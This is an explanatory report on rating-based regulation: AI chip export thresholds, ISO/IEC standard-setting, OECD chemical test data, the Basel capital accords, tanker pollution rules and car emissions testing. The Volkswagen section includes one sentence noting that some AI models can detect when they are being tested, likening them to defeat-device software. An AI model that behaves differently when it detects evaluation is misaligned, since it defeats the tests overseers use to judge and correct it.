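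In October 2022 the Bureau introduced its own controls on AI chips for China. They used a measure that multiplied speed by the length of the numbers, and a year later the Bureau clarified it and named it Total Processing Performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The formula multiplies by 2 because these are two steps of arithmetic. If a chip works with several bit lengths, the exporter uses whichever gives the highest TPP.

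The H100 can do about 494.7 trillion multiply-accumulates per second with 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 494.7 × 16, or about 15,830. With 8-bit numbers it is twice as fast, but each operation counts half as much, so the result is the same. Manufacturers also advertise a figure twice as high for calculations that skip zeros, but under the rule, exporters must ignore it.

Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, counting only the parts made with modern, non-planar transistors. The H100 measures 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of 19.4. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), data-centre chips fall into two controlled groups:

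| Group | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Most powerful | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Most powerful | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Less powerful | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| Less powerful | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

The H100 is well within the first group. Chips for other uses, such as gaming, are exempt below a TPP of 4,800. Under the rule, the Bureau would presume that licences for China should be refused, but exporters could sell chips in the less powerful group there if they notified the Bureau first and it did not object.

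### Chips made to fit the rule

The 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it had a rating of at least 4,800 on the measure that became TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both thresholds, with a rating of 4,992 and a link speed of exactly 600. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same rating but a link speed of 400. It later made the H800 by slowing the links of the H100.

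Slower links matter when thousands of chips train a model together, but engineers can partly make up for them by arranging the work so that chips exchange less data. In 2023 the Bureau concluded that some unrestricted chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". It dropped the link-speed test, which brought the A800 and H800 under export controls.

The Bureau added performance density to prevent another workaround, buying many small chips in place of a few large ones. If a manufacturer cut the A100 in half, each half would have a TPP of 2,496, well below 4,800, but its area would also halve, so its density would stay at 6.0, just over the limit of 5.92. Quarter-size chips would fall outside the density limit because their TPP of 1,248 is below the minimum of 1,600, but the customer would need four times as many chips and many more connections between them.

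Nvidia responded with the H20, a chip as large as the H100 with much of its arithmetic disabled.

| Chip | TPP | Link speed (gigabytes per second) | Density | Restricted by 2022 limits? | Restricted by 2023 limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,830 | 900 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,830 | 400 | 19.4 | No | Yes |
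| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No | No |

The H20 is about 1 per cent below the TPP limit of 2,400. It kept the fast memory and links that help a finished model answer users quickly, so TPP understated its value for that purpose. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence for the H20 anyway, and began granting licences that summer. In January 2026 the Bureau agreed to consider sales to China case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000, provided their memory was not too fast. That range includes the H200, a successor to the H100.

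None of this involved false reporting. Nvidia published accurate specifications and the Bureau could calculate the ratings itself, so inspections of the kind that worried the nuclear negotiators would not have helped. The second redesign did at least reduce the chip's arithmetic performance. The A800 had matched the A100 on that measure, while the H20 fell about 85 per cent below the H100.

### The rules in late 2026

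A customer can also use a chip without importing it, by renting time in a foreign data centre. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, which includes China. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12,000,000, or about 758 H100s.

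The Bureau of Industry and Security adds together data centres that share work over a network, so operators cannot avoid the threshold by spreading chips across buildings. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider whether to separate the computing that serves these customers from the rest. The Bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts the systems that shops and social media companies use to make recommendations. It also extends licensing to chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company, because the Bureau sees a high risk of resale in those countries.

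The United States wrote these rules alone, but they apply to many foreign-made chips because they also cover products made with American technology. APP remains the multilateral metric for computers under the Wassenaar Arrangement, which does not include China. The EU's common control list defines APP, and *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) makes that list binding in every member state.

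The EU began to control some AI chips more or less on its own initiative. Its latest update covers advanced chips with "one or more digital processing units", according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026), and the Bureau's 2023 rule uses the same phrase. The update took effect on 20 November 2026, a day after the new American rule. AEB's *Check your material master* (2026) lists the additional integrated circuits under entry 3A501. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* describes this "500" series of entries, which is for items that the multilateral groups have not agreed to control.

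Wassenaar's members can still agree on some items by consensus, and the same EU update included changes they agreed in 2025. But any member can block a decision, including Russia, whose relations with most of the others collapsed after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Governments that want stricter controls now avoid such vetoes by making parallel commitments. In May 2025 all the EU's members told the Commission that they had accepted "further commitments", also as members of Wassenaar, to control additional items. This wording helped because EU law ties the common list to internationally agreed controls.

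An EU country can also publish its own national control list, and other EU countries may then require licences for the same items, according to Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026). Finland's list covers graphics processors and other AI chips.

### Ratings of speed and totals of work

CTP, APP and TPP all measure how fast hardware could run. Training compute is the total work done, so it also depends on how long the chips run and how much of their capacity is used. A data centre at the new American threshold of 12,000,000 TPP has a peak speed of 7.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers. At 40 per cent of that speed, it would take about 386 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. With 8-bit numbers, the same chips could do it in about 193 days, although their TPP would be no higher.

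The US AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 included an export control based on training compute. It would have required licences to export the weights (learned numbers) of some models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Bureau never enforced the rule, and in November 2026 it formally removed the control on weights but kept TPP as the measure for chips. Exporters can calculate a chip's TPP from its specifications, whereas a control on training compute requires rules for counting a training run's FLOP and access to the developer's records.

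## How does a voluntary standard spread without a treaty?

The United States could impose its chip ratings on foreign firms because those firms depended on American technology. Most technical standards start without that kind of power. A committee publishes a text that firms and governments are free to ignore. Some standards still become hard to avoid. Chemical companies follow common rules for safety tests so that they don't have to repeat the tests in every market, and more than 100 countries copied a rule on bank capital that twelve countries had written for their own banks.

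### How ISO and IEC write a standard

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), its counterpart for electrical technology, have national standards bodies as members, one for each country. A national body that wants to help write a standard joins the relevant committee as a participating member, which obliges it to vote. The two organisations run some committees jointly, including the one on AI. In a set of directives that now applies to both organisations, ISO/IEC (2026) set out these steps:

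| Stage | What happens | Usual time | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Participating members vote on whether to start | 12 weeks | Two-thirds of those voting agree, and at least four or five offer experts |
| Working draft | The experts write a text | Not fixed | The experts reach consensus |
| Committee draft | National bodies comment | 8 to 16 weeks | The committee's chair judges that there is consensus |
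| Enquiry draft | All national bodies vote | 12 weeks | Two-thirds of participating members' votes are in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes are against |
| Final draft | All national bodies vote again | 6 weeks | The same as for the enquiry draft |

At their default lengths, the ballots and the comment period take 38 weeks in total, and drafting takes most of the remaining time. A project has 36 months to reach the final draft, not counting time spent on interlaboratory comparisons, and may get one extension of up to 12 months. The organisations automatically cancel a project that misses its deadline. A committee that cannot settle the technical issues in time may publish a Technical Specification, a less authoritative document, while it keeps working.

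The directives define consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition" from an important part of the interests concerned, so it does not have to be unanimous. The chair has to hear such opposition and try to resolve it, but nobody has a veto. By contrast, Russia can block a change to the Wassenaar Arrangement's control list, and India blocked the test ban treaty at the Geneva conference.

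A draft can meet one voting condition and fail the other. Suppose 30 participating members vote on an enquiry draft, 21 for and 9 against. The 70 per cent support satisfies the two-thirds rule, but the draft fails because 30 per cent of the votes are negative, which is over the one-quarter limit. If ten other countries also voted in favour, it would pass, since only 22.5 per cent of the votes would be negative. It would also pass if two of the nine opponents had given no technical reasons, because the organisations ignore such votes and the remaining 7 negative votes out of 28 would be exactly a quarter.

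By the time most countries vote, the experts have usually made the main decisions. A country that can pay specialists to attend meetings for three years therefore has more influence than its single vote gives it. This fits Mattli and Büthe's claim that early and well-organised participants tend to get the rule they want.

### How trade law gives a voluntary text weight

ISO standards are voluntary, but the World Trade Organization's (WTO) Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires member governments to base product regulations on the relevant international standard, if one exists. If a government does so for a recognised purpose such as safety, other members must presume that the regulation is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade, although they can try to prove otherwise.

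A government may depart from a standard that would be ineffective or inappropriate for the government's purpose, for example because of the country's climate. That purpose can be to protect national security, health or the environment. The preamble, reproduced with the WTO's *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, recognises that no country should be prevented from taking measures to protect its essential security.

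A dispute over tinned fish shows how much the rule can matter. The European Union reserved the name "sardines" for one species, found mainly in European waters. A voluntary international food standard also allowed the name for related species, as long as the label distinguished them. Peru, which exported one of these species, complained to the WTO and won in 2002. The EU then changed its regulation, although it had never agreed to be bound by the food standard.

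The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade does not list the organisations whose standards count as international. A WTO committee has set six principles for how such standards should be made, including transparency, openness and consensus, and ISO and IEC designed their procedures to satisfy them. Under the agreement, governments must also make their central standards bodies follow a code of good practice, and must take reasonable measures to get local and private bodies to do the same (Du, *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*).

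This pressure is limited because the agreement covers goods but not services and does not oblige a country to regulate anything. The pressure also depends on another government caring enough to bring a case.

### Chemical tests that count in every member country

Before a company can sell a new pesticide, it has to show regulators how toxic the substance is, often by dosing animals for months. In the late 1970s the United States and the European Community both introduced broader laws on chemicals. Companies might now have to run the same study twice because two regulators wanted slightly different methods.

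The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, adopted its Mutual Acceptance of Data system on 12 May 1981. The system has two technical parts. Test guidelines describe how to carry out each study, including which animals to use and for how long. The principles of good laboratory practice cover how a laboratory plans a study, keeps its raw data and reports the results. American regulators had drawn up similar rules in 1976, after inspectors found careless and falsified animal studies. The United States led the group of experts from 17 countries who wrote the OECD version.

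The system is less voluntary than an ISO standard, because a decision of the OECD's governing council binds every member that does not abstain. According to the OECD, members must accept data from another member's laboratory if it followed the guidelines and the principles, but the council only recommended that they use the guidelines in their own testing. Regulators can still draw their own conclusions from the data, so two countries can accept the same study and disagree on whether to ban the chemical.

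Governments found it harder to agree on which tests to demand. The OECD's *Legal Acts / Standards* lists a December 1982 decision that called for "sufficient information" on a new chemical before its sale, a phrase that gave each country wide discretion.

Mutual recognition is risky when the manufacturer pays the laboratory, since both may prefer a reassuring result. In 1989 the OECD therefore required its members to check laboratories. Government inspectors visit the laboratories and compare the reports of finished studies with the raw data. Members have to accept data only from countries that run such a programme. Inspectors can find out whether a laboratory did what it reported, but a well-documented study may still be a poor guide to how a chemical affects people.

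Since 1997, countries outside the OECD have been able to join by accepting the same obligations. By 2019, six had become full participants: Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore and South Africa. Joining lets a country's laboratories sell their studies to companies that need approval in any other participating country, but the country must first pay for an inspection system that the existing members trust.

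### How the OECD calculates the savings

The OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* estimates that this work, together with related work such as common report formats, saves governments and companies about €309 million a year after costs. Most of the figure comes from a short calculation about pesticides. Companies bring out 11 new pesticides a year, and testing each one costs about €21.5 million, or €236.5 million in total. They sell each product in an average of 3.5 regions. Without the system, the OECD assumes, each region after the first would reject 35 per cent of the data, and companies would have to repeat those tests:

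€236.5 million × 35% × 2.5 = €206.9 million

The same method gives savings of €61.3 million for biocides, such as disinfectants and wood preservatives. New industrial chemicals add €44.7 million, including some savings from predicting toxicity with computer models instead of testing. Governments and the OECD spend only about €8.4 million a year on the programme, mainly for meetings, experts and administration.

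Nobody can observe how much data regulators would reject if the system did not exist. The 35 per cent estimate comes from surveys of companies that benefit from the system, and the OECD was assessing its own programme. The OECD calls the estimate conservative because it considers regulators unlikely to accept as much as 65 per cent of data produced with foreign methods. If they rejected only 10 per cent, the saving on pesticides would fall to about €59 million, which is still seven times the cost of the whole programme. The exact total is therefore doubtful, but the rejection rate would have to be far below 35 per cent for the programme to cost more than it saves.

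### The deal that made the 8 per cent rule

A bank's capital is, roughly, the money its owners stand to lose before depositors and other creditors do. More capital makes a bank safer but usually less profitable, so a country that demands more than its neighbours may put its banks at a disadvantage. After Latin American governments stopped paying their debts in 1982, the US Congress wanted American banks to hold more capital. The banks objected that foreign rivals, especially Japanese ones, could lend more cheaply because they held less capital.

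The Basel Committee was the natural place to settle this. It is a group of bank supervisors from the main financial powers that meets at the Bank for International Settlements in Switzerland. Its talks on common capital rules moved slowly until January 1987, when the American and British authorities announced a joint proposal. They supervised banking in New York and London, where every large international bank wanted to do business. For the reasons Simmons gives, the Committee had a text eleven months later. It published the final accord in July 1988.

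Britain had little to lose because its banks already met the new minimum. According to *How Banking Crises Drive Capital Regulation*, the Bank of England had also used risk weights since 1980, counting some assets more heavily than others when it judged whether a bank had enough capital. American regulators had relied mainly on a plain ratio of capital to total assets, so the United States, which had the largest market, moved towards Britain's method. Simmons's account explains why the other countries followed, but it would not have predicted the American shift.

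The accord required capital of at least 8 per cent of a bank's risk-weighted assets. To calculate these, a bank multiplied each asset by a fixed weight:

| Asset of $100 million | Weight | Minimum capital |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds of an OECD government | 0% | None |
| Loan to a bank in an OECD country | 20% | $1.6 million |
| Home mortgages | 50% | $4 million |
| Loan to a company | 100% | $8 million |
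| Dollar loan to a government outside the OECD | 100% | $8 million |

At least half of the capital had to be the strongest kind, mainly shareholders' equity and published reserves. The negotiators bargained over what could make up the rest. Britain benefited from the inclusion of subordinated debt, which a bank repays only after its other debts. Japan's banks held large amounts of shares that had risen in value, and they could count 45 per cent of those unrealised gains as capital.

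These concessions made agreement easier but weakened the common measure. *Impact of the 1988 Basle Accord on International Banks* (1996) found that shareholders in Japanese banks gained about 32 per cent from the accord, while the effects on shareholders elsewhere were not significant. This suggests that investors did not expect the accord to remove the Japanese advantage that American banks had complained about. Share prices reflect expectations, however, so the result does not show what happened to lending afterwards.

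### From twelve countries to more than a hundred

The accord was not a treaty, and the Committee had no power to enforce it. Each government had to put it into its own law or supervisory practice. White (1996) writes in *International Agreements in the Area of Banking and Finance* that such agreements spread to other countries "only by force of example". According to Quillin, over 100 countries had implemented the accord by the late 1990s, without any systematic political effort to get them to do so.

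Quillin observes that supervisors wanted others to see them enforcing the standard, and that banks wanted to comply with it. A bank that borrows abroad has to convince lenders that it is sound, and a familiar ratio is an easy way to do so. The United States also applied some official pressure. A 1991 law required the Federal Reserve and the Treasury to compare foreign capital standards with the Basel accord and produce guidelines, which led to their *Capital Equivalency Report* (1992). Foreign banks that wanted to expand in the United States had good reason to care about the comparison.

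It is hard to tell how much each of these influences mattered, because governments also copy rules to avoid designing their own. The number of countries that adopted the accord is also weak evidence of compliance. A supervisor can announce the 8 per cent minimum and then let banks value bad loans as if borrowers will repay them, which overstates the banks' capital ratios.

The Basel accord changed what supervisors paid attention to. *From Basel to bailouts* (2015) argues that most European countries had previously used many tools, including limits on lending and rules about how much cash banks held. The accord covered only capital and the risk that borrowers would not repay.

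### When banks measured their own risk

The fixed weights were easy to check but crude. A loan to a strong company required as much capital as a loan to a struggling one, so banks had a reason to prefer the riskier loan, which paid more interest. Large banks already had statistical models of their risks and lobbied for permission to use them. The Committee allowed this for trading in 1996 and for loans in Basel II, its revised 2004 accord, provided that national supervisors approved the models.

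For loans, a bank using the more advanced version estimates how likely each borrower is to default and what share of the loan the bank would lose if they did. The Committee's formula turns these estimates into a risk weight, which is proportional to the share lost. A bank that expects a default to wipe out 50 per cent of a loan therefore needs two and a half times as much capital as one that expects to lose 20 per cent, even if they agree about the chance of default.

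The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (July 2013) reports an exercise much like an interlaboratory comparison. Thirty-two large banks estimated the risk of lending to borrowers on a common list of 46 governments, 77 banks and 1,287 companies, with each bank covering only the borrowers it lent to. The banks mostly agreed on which borrowers were riskier, but not on how risky they were. For many of the governments, the middle half of the banks' estimates of the share of a loan lost in a default spanned 25 to 35 percentage points.

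The Committee then calculated how a reported capital ratio of 10 per cent would have changed if each bank had used the median risk weights. The ratios would have ranged from 7.8 to 11.8 per cent, with 22 of the 32 banks staying within one percentage point of 10 per cent. These figures are rough because the calculation assumed that each bank treated its other loans to governments, banks and companies in the same way as the ones in the exercise.

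The results do not show that the banks with low estimates were cheating. Governments and large companies rarely default, so banks had little data on past losses and often relied on judgement. Some banks did tend to estimate lower chances of default for borrowers from their own region. The Committee also found that up to three-quarters of the variation in banks' average risk weights came from real differences in what they owned, which a risk-based rule is supposed to reflect.

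Banks' models of trading risk also produced different results. In December 2013 the Basel Committee reported on 17 banks that had calculated the capital needed for an identical set of investments. The lowest figure was €6.3 million and the highest €19.7 million. National supervisors multiply the models' results by a safety factor, but setting every factor to its minimum did not change the range. Some of the spread came from choices such as how many years of market data to use. When the Committee standardized three of these choices for one widely used measure of risk, the variation fell by only about a third.

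Laboratories using different mice had faced a similar problem, because they too could rank samples correctly but disagree about their strength. They solved it by testing a shared reference alongside each sample. Banks have no equivalent reference, because there is no loan whose true risk everyone knows, and a default years later does not prove that a risk estimate of 1 per cent was wrong. The Committee also did not want complete uniformity, because banks with identical models might all sell the same investments at once.

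In 2017 the Basel Committee limited how far banks could reduce their capital requirements by using their own models. It agreed on a floor, under which a bank's risk-weighted assets cannot fall below 72.5 per cent of what the standard method gives. Suppose a bank has $100 billion of risk-weighted assets by the standard method and $60 billion by its own models. Under the floor, it has to use $72.5 billion, which raises its minimum capital from $4.8 billion to $5.8 billion. Grant Thornton's *The Tower of Basel III* finds material differences in how governments have adopted this round of rules, including the floor itself, so international banks have to comply with several versions.

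### Why others joined, and who had no say

Mutual Acceptance of Data spread because it saved money, and the savings grew as more countries joined. Companies could use one study in more places, while governments still decided which chemicals to allow. The system's spread resembles Barrett's model of a standard that becomes more attractive with each new member, except that no critical mass was necessary, because even two countries that accept each other's data save money from the first day.

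Countries outside the Basel Committee could have set their own minimum for bank capital, but copying the accord gave them credibility with foreign lenders and supervisors. This fits Simmons's account, though it is not an independent test because bank capital was one of her own examples. She also expected the international body to do little monitoring, and she was right while the accord fixed the risk weights. Once banks estimated their own risks, they could gain by underestimating them, and the Committee eventually started a programme to check on the banks.

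The Basel accord spread faster than the OECD system partly because it demanded less. About ninety countries that had no part in writing the accord implemented it within roughly a decade, without passing any entry test. Only six non-members fully joined the OECD system in the first 22 years it was open to them, and each had to show that its government inspected laboratories properly. A foreign regulator can rely on a study from one of those six, but it learns much less from hearing that a country uses Basel's 8 per cent ratio.

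In both cases a small group of rich countries wrote the rules. American and European interests largely shaped the OECD's work on chemicals, and countries that imported the products had to accept tests they had not helped to choose. Still, a country that stayed out could keep its own methods, and the only disadvantage was that its companies might have to repeat tests.

The Basel accord could hurt a country whether or not it adopted the rules. Under the 1988 weights, a bank in New York needed no capital for a loan to an OECD government but $8 million for a $100 million loan to a government outside the OECD, however sound its finances. The countries that paid more to borrow as a result had no seat on the Basel Committee. According to *Global Banking Regulation*, the Committee's members saw its informality as an advantage because it let them agree "below the political radar", and this also made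 it easy to leave others out. China, India and Brazil joined in 2009, and most of the countries that use the Committee's rules are still not members.

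## What happens when the measured party can shape the result?

Banks that modelled their own risks could reduce their required capital by estimating those risks to be lower. Shipowners and carmakers could also influence the measurements regulators used to judge them. Tanker crews could discharge oil at sea unobserved, and carmakers could prepare cars for a laboratory test they knew second by second. Governments had more success with tankers when they checked equipment instead of discharges. The European Union kept measuring car emissions but changed the test and began collecting data from the road.

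### Two rules for oil tankers

An empty tanker needs weight to stay stable on its way to collect more oil. Until the 1950s, captains filled some cargo tanks with sea water and washed out the others. About 0.4 per cent of the cargo, or 400 tons on an average voyage, still clung to the tanks, and the crew pumped it overboard with the water. Mitchell (1995), in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*, estimates that tankers released a million tons or more a year this way, about twice as much as accidents did.

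MARPOL, the treaty on pollution from ships that governments negotiated in the 1970s, limits these discharges in three ways:

- Within 50 miles of a coast, the water must leave no visible trace of oil.
- Further out, a tanker may discharge no more than 60 litres of oil per mile.
- Over a whole voyage in ballast, it may discharge no more than 1/15,000 of its cargo capacity.

The limit for a tanker carrying 100,000 tons is about 6.7 tons per voyage, compared with the 400 tons that would otherwise go overboard. If every captain had obeyed, the limits would have almost ended this kind of pollution.

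MARPOL also requires equipment. Separate ballast tanks keep sea water away from the oil, and crude oil washing cleans the cargo tanks with oil instead of water. Large tankers built before 1980 needed one or the other, those built from 1980 to 1982 needed separate ballast tanks, and later ones needed both.

Mitchell (1994), in *Regime design matters*, found "dramatically higher" compliance with the equipment rule than with the discharge limits. By the early 1990s, well over 90 per cent of large tankers had the equipment required for their age, while many crews still broke the discharge limits.

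### Why shipowners fitted the tanks

To enforce the discharge limits near a coast, a patrol had to spot the oil and link it to a ship. Further out, only the country where the ship was registered could prosecute, and that country might be far away and uninterested. Inspectors at oil-loading ports could more easily enforce the limit on total discharge per voyage, because a tanker that arrived with clean tanks had almost certainly dumped its oil. But oil exporters had little to gain from delaying the ships that carried their product.

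Any port could check whether a ship had separate ballast tanks and detain it if it didn't. If patrols catch one illegal discharge in 50, the fine has to be more than 50 times what the crew saved by dumping the oil to deter them. An inspector who checks for the tanks will almost always notice if they are missing, so a penalty slightly larger than the cost of the tanks is enough.

Most tanker owners had no chance to break the equipment rule, because the shipyard, the classification society and the insurer would all have had to go along with leaving out the tanks. A classification society is a private body that inspects a ship during construction and issues a certificate, which insurers want to see. Maritime Reporter (1992) warned that these societies competed so fiercely for business that a substandard ship could probably get a certificate from one of them. However, a missing set of tanks is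 harder to overlook than worn steel.

Mitchell attributes the difference in compliance to the design of the rules, because both applied to the same countries over the same period and owners had strong economic reasons to break either. The comparison is good, but the study cannot show how much each difference between the rules contributed. Violations of the equipment rule were easier to see, more countries could punish them, and detention hurt owners more than a fine.

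### The price of an indirect measure

Most shipping countries opposed the equipment rule. Separate ballast tanks added $5 million to the price of a new tanker and $1,500 to the cost of each voyage, while careful work by the crew could protect the sea just as well and save $17,000 worth of oil per voyage. Oil companies liked the discharge limits because they owned the oil that would be saved. Independent shipowners carrying other people's oil had much less to gain, which helps to explain why crews ignored a rule that appeared to save money.

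The shipping countries gave in largely to avoid an American proposal for double hulls, which would have cost even more. *Intentional Oil Pollution* (Mitchell 1993) describes how Britain led the earlier, unsuccessful efforts before the United States took over, with stronger environmental preferences and more power to influence others. This fits Simmons's prediction that a dominant country will apply pressure when others gain by resisting.

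The equipment rule also measured pollution only indirectly. An inspector could see from the tanks what a ship was able to do, but not how much oil its crew had discharged, and crews could still dump the residue from washing. The title of a Riviera trade article, *Why ballast water rules approve systems but do not police discharges*, suggests the same problem exists for ships that treat their ballast water to kill invasive organisms.

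### The laboratory cycle

European regulators measured cars' exhaust emissions only in a laboratory. Under the New European Driving Cycle, a driver followed a fixed pattern of speeds on rollers for about 20 minutes. The acceleration was gentle, the car stood still for about a quarter of the time, and the air conditioning was off. These fixed conditions made results easy to reproduce and compare. From 2009 the EU used the results to set binding targets for each carmaker's average carbon dioxide (CO₂) emissions, with penalties for missing them. Many member states also based car taxes on the test results.

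Almost all the carbon in fuel becomes CO₂, so a driver's record of fuel and distance is enough to calculate a car's CO₂ emissions on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group that campaigns for stricter testing, collected such records from a German website. The table uses the European averages in ICCT's *From Laboratory to Road* (2017). The gap is the difference between road and laboratory emissions, as a percentage of laboratory emissions.

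| Year | Laboratory (g of CO₂ per km) | Road, estimated (g of CO₂ per km) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 170 | 181 | 6% |
| 2002 | 167 | 182 | 9% |
| 2003 | 166 | 181 | 9% |
| 2004 | 164 | 181 | 10% |
| 2005 | 163 | 183 | 12% |
| 2006 | 162 | 182 | 12% |
| 2007 | 159 | 181 | 14% |
| 2008 | 154 | 178 | 16% |
| 2009 | 146 | 172 | 18% |
| 2010 | 140 | 169 | 21% |
| 2011 | 136 | 168 | 24% |
| 2012 | 132 | 168 | 27% |
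| 2013 | 127 | 166 | 31% |
| 2014 | 123 | 166 | 35% |
| 2015 | 120 | 165 | 38% |
| 2016 | 118 | 165 | 40% |

Between 2009 and 2016, the laboratory figure fell by 28 grams per kilometre and the road figure by only 7. Carmakers met their 2015 target two years early, but three-quarters of the laboratory improvement did not appear on the road. The gap grew in all 14 data sets that the ICCT examined, from eight countries, so the pattern does not depend on one website.

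The gap was larger for drivers who described their style as speedy than for those who drove economically, but it grew for both groups, so drivers were not the main cause. A fixed difference also looks larger as a percentage when the official figure falls, but this explains only part of the growth. Measured against the 2001 laboratory figure throughout, the gap would still have reached 29 per cent by 2016.

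Most of the growth in the gap came from carmakers getting better at the test. Before a test, engineers measure how strongly air and tyres slow the car, and the laboratory sets its rollers to match. Carmakers supplied these resistance values, and regulators did not check them. Independent testers measured higher values. *From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz et al., 2019) cites one study attributing more than a third of the gap to these values, and another attributing more than half to tolerances in the laboratory procedure. Carmakers also paid the companies that ran the tests, much as shipowners paid classification societies.

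Much of this was legal, like the chips Nvidia designed to fit the American export rules. The ICCT's Uwe Tietge attributed the United States' smaller problem with fuel figures to independent checks on cars already in use (CleanTechnica's *ICCT* (2017)), but those checks did not prevent a different kind of cheating.

### How road tests exposed Volkswagen

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. In 2014 engineers at West Virginia University, working for the ICCT, published measurements of these emissions from three diesel cars, which they had driven on American roads with a portable analyser. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and another 5 to 20 times, although both had passed the official laboratory test. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed at or below the limit.

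California's regulators repeated the measurements and asked Volkswagen to explain them. The company blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update, but the emissions remained too high. In September 2015 it admitted that its software could detect a laboratory test from signals such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on rollers. The software, installed in about 11 million cars worldwide, turned the pollution controls fully on for the test and weakened them on the road.

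Even an independent tester would not have caught Volkswagen by repeating the laboratory test, because the software would have detected that test too. The American engineers were not looking for fraud, but they measured the cars in conditions that the software did not recognise as a test. Some AI models can also detect when they are being tested.

### A worldwide cycle and a test on the road

The United Nations' World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations had adopted a new laboratory test, the Worldwide harmonized Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), in March 2014, before the scandal broke. The forum's experts built the test's driving cycle from recordings of real driving in Europe, India, Japan, South Korea and the United States. The cycle lasts 30 minutes instead of 20, covers twice the distance, and includes higher speeds and less time standing still. The WLTP also has stricter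 rules for preparing the car.

The forum adopts global regulations by consensus, but governments do not have to put them into national law. The EU required the new test for new car models from September 2017 and extended it to all new cars over the next few years. Japan adopted it without the fastest part of the cycle. The United States had helped with the research but kept its own tests. China used the new cycle for its pollution limits but rated electric cars on a Chinese one, and India kept a modified version of the old European cycle. A test's faults also affect other countries that use it. Australian car buyers, for example, had relied on the old European figures, according to Carsales' *Test v real-world fuel consumption gap widens*.

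The EU also introduced road tests for nitrogen oxides in 2016 and made them binding for new models in 2017. A tester drives in ordinary traffic with a portable analyser, so the carmaker knows the permitted range of conditions but not the exact drive. At first a car could emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, which for a diesel meant 168 milligrams per kilometre instead of 80. The EU later reduced this allowance.

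The road test did not limit CO₂. EU law instead requires national authorities to check official values by testing cars already in use, and new cars have had to carry fuel meters since 2021 (European Commission).

### The gap that remains

The new test immediately narrowed the gap between official and real-world CO2 emissions. For cars built in 2018, Dornoff, Valverde Morales and Tietge (2024), in *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?*, calculated a gap of 7.7 per cent under the new test, compared with 32.7 per cent under the old one. By 2022 the gap under the new test had grown to 14.1 per cent. The carmakers' association ACEA objected that drivers who log their fuel online are not representative, and that the official fuel meters had not yet collected enough data to show a trend (Euractiv's *Car emissions 14% higher than advertised by manufacturers, study finds*).

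Data from the meters in about 8 million cars show that ACEA was right about the sample, but that the real gap was larger. Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026), in *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?*, give these averages by year of registration:

| Type of car | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrol, diesel and ordinary hybrid | 18% | 18% | 19% |
| Plug-in hybrid | 265% | 323% | 401% |

With updated methods, the website's data gave a gap of only 11 to 12 per cent for the same years. Company cars may explain much of the difference, because they tend to use more fuel and the website has few of them. The ICCT's earlier work therefore underestimated the gap and may have overestimated how fast it was growing. The 2023 figures are less certain than the others because they cover only about one car in seven.

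The official emissions figure for a plug-in hybrid depends on the share of driving assumed to be on battery power. Suppose a car emits 150 grams per kilometre when its engine is running and nothing when it uses the battery. If the assumed share is 80 per cent, the official figure is 30 grams. If the owner drives only 30 per cent of the distance on the battery, the car emits an average of 105 grams, which is 250 per cent more than the official figure. The assumed share depends on the car's electric range, so a carmaker can improve the official figure by fitting a bigger battery, whether or not the owner ever plugs the car in. The EU plans to adjust the assumption in 2027.

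Between 2018 and 2023, official average emissions from new cars fell by 28 per cent, but average emissions on the road fell by 15 per cent. Almost all of the on-road reduction came from sales of electric cars. Excluding zero-emission cars, the official average fell by 16 per cent and the on-road average by only 1 per cent.

### Correcting one measure with another

The EU could use the fuel meters to correct the laboratory results. Dornoff and colleagues propose a method and illustrate it with a carmaker whose petrol cars officially average 80 grams in 2027, exactly on target. The carmaker's gap was 12 per cent in 2021 and 2022, then rose to 16 per cent in 2023 and 20 per cent in 2024.

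1. The regulator adds the average of the last two gaps, 18 per cent, to the official figure, which gives 94.4 grams on the road.
2. It adds 3.8 grams to make up for the excess emissions of the cars sold in 2023.
3. It divides the total of 98.2 grams by 1.12, which removes the original 12 per cent gap.

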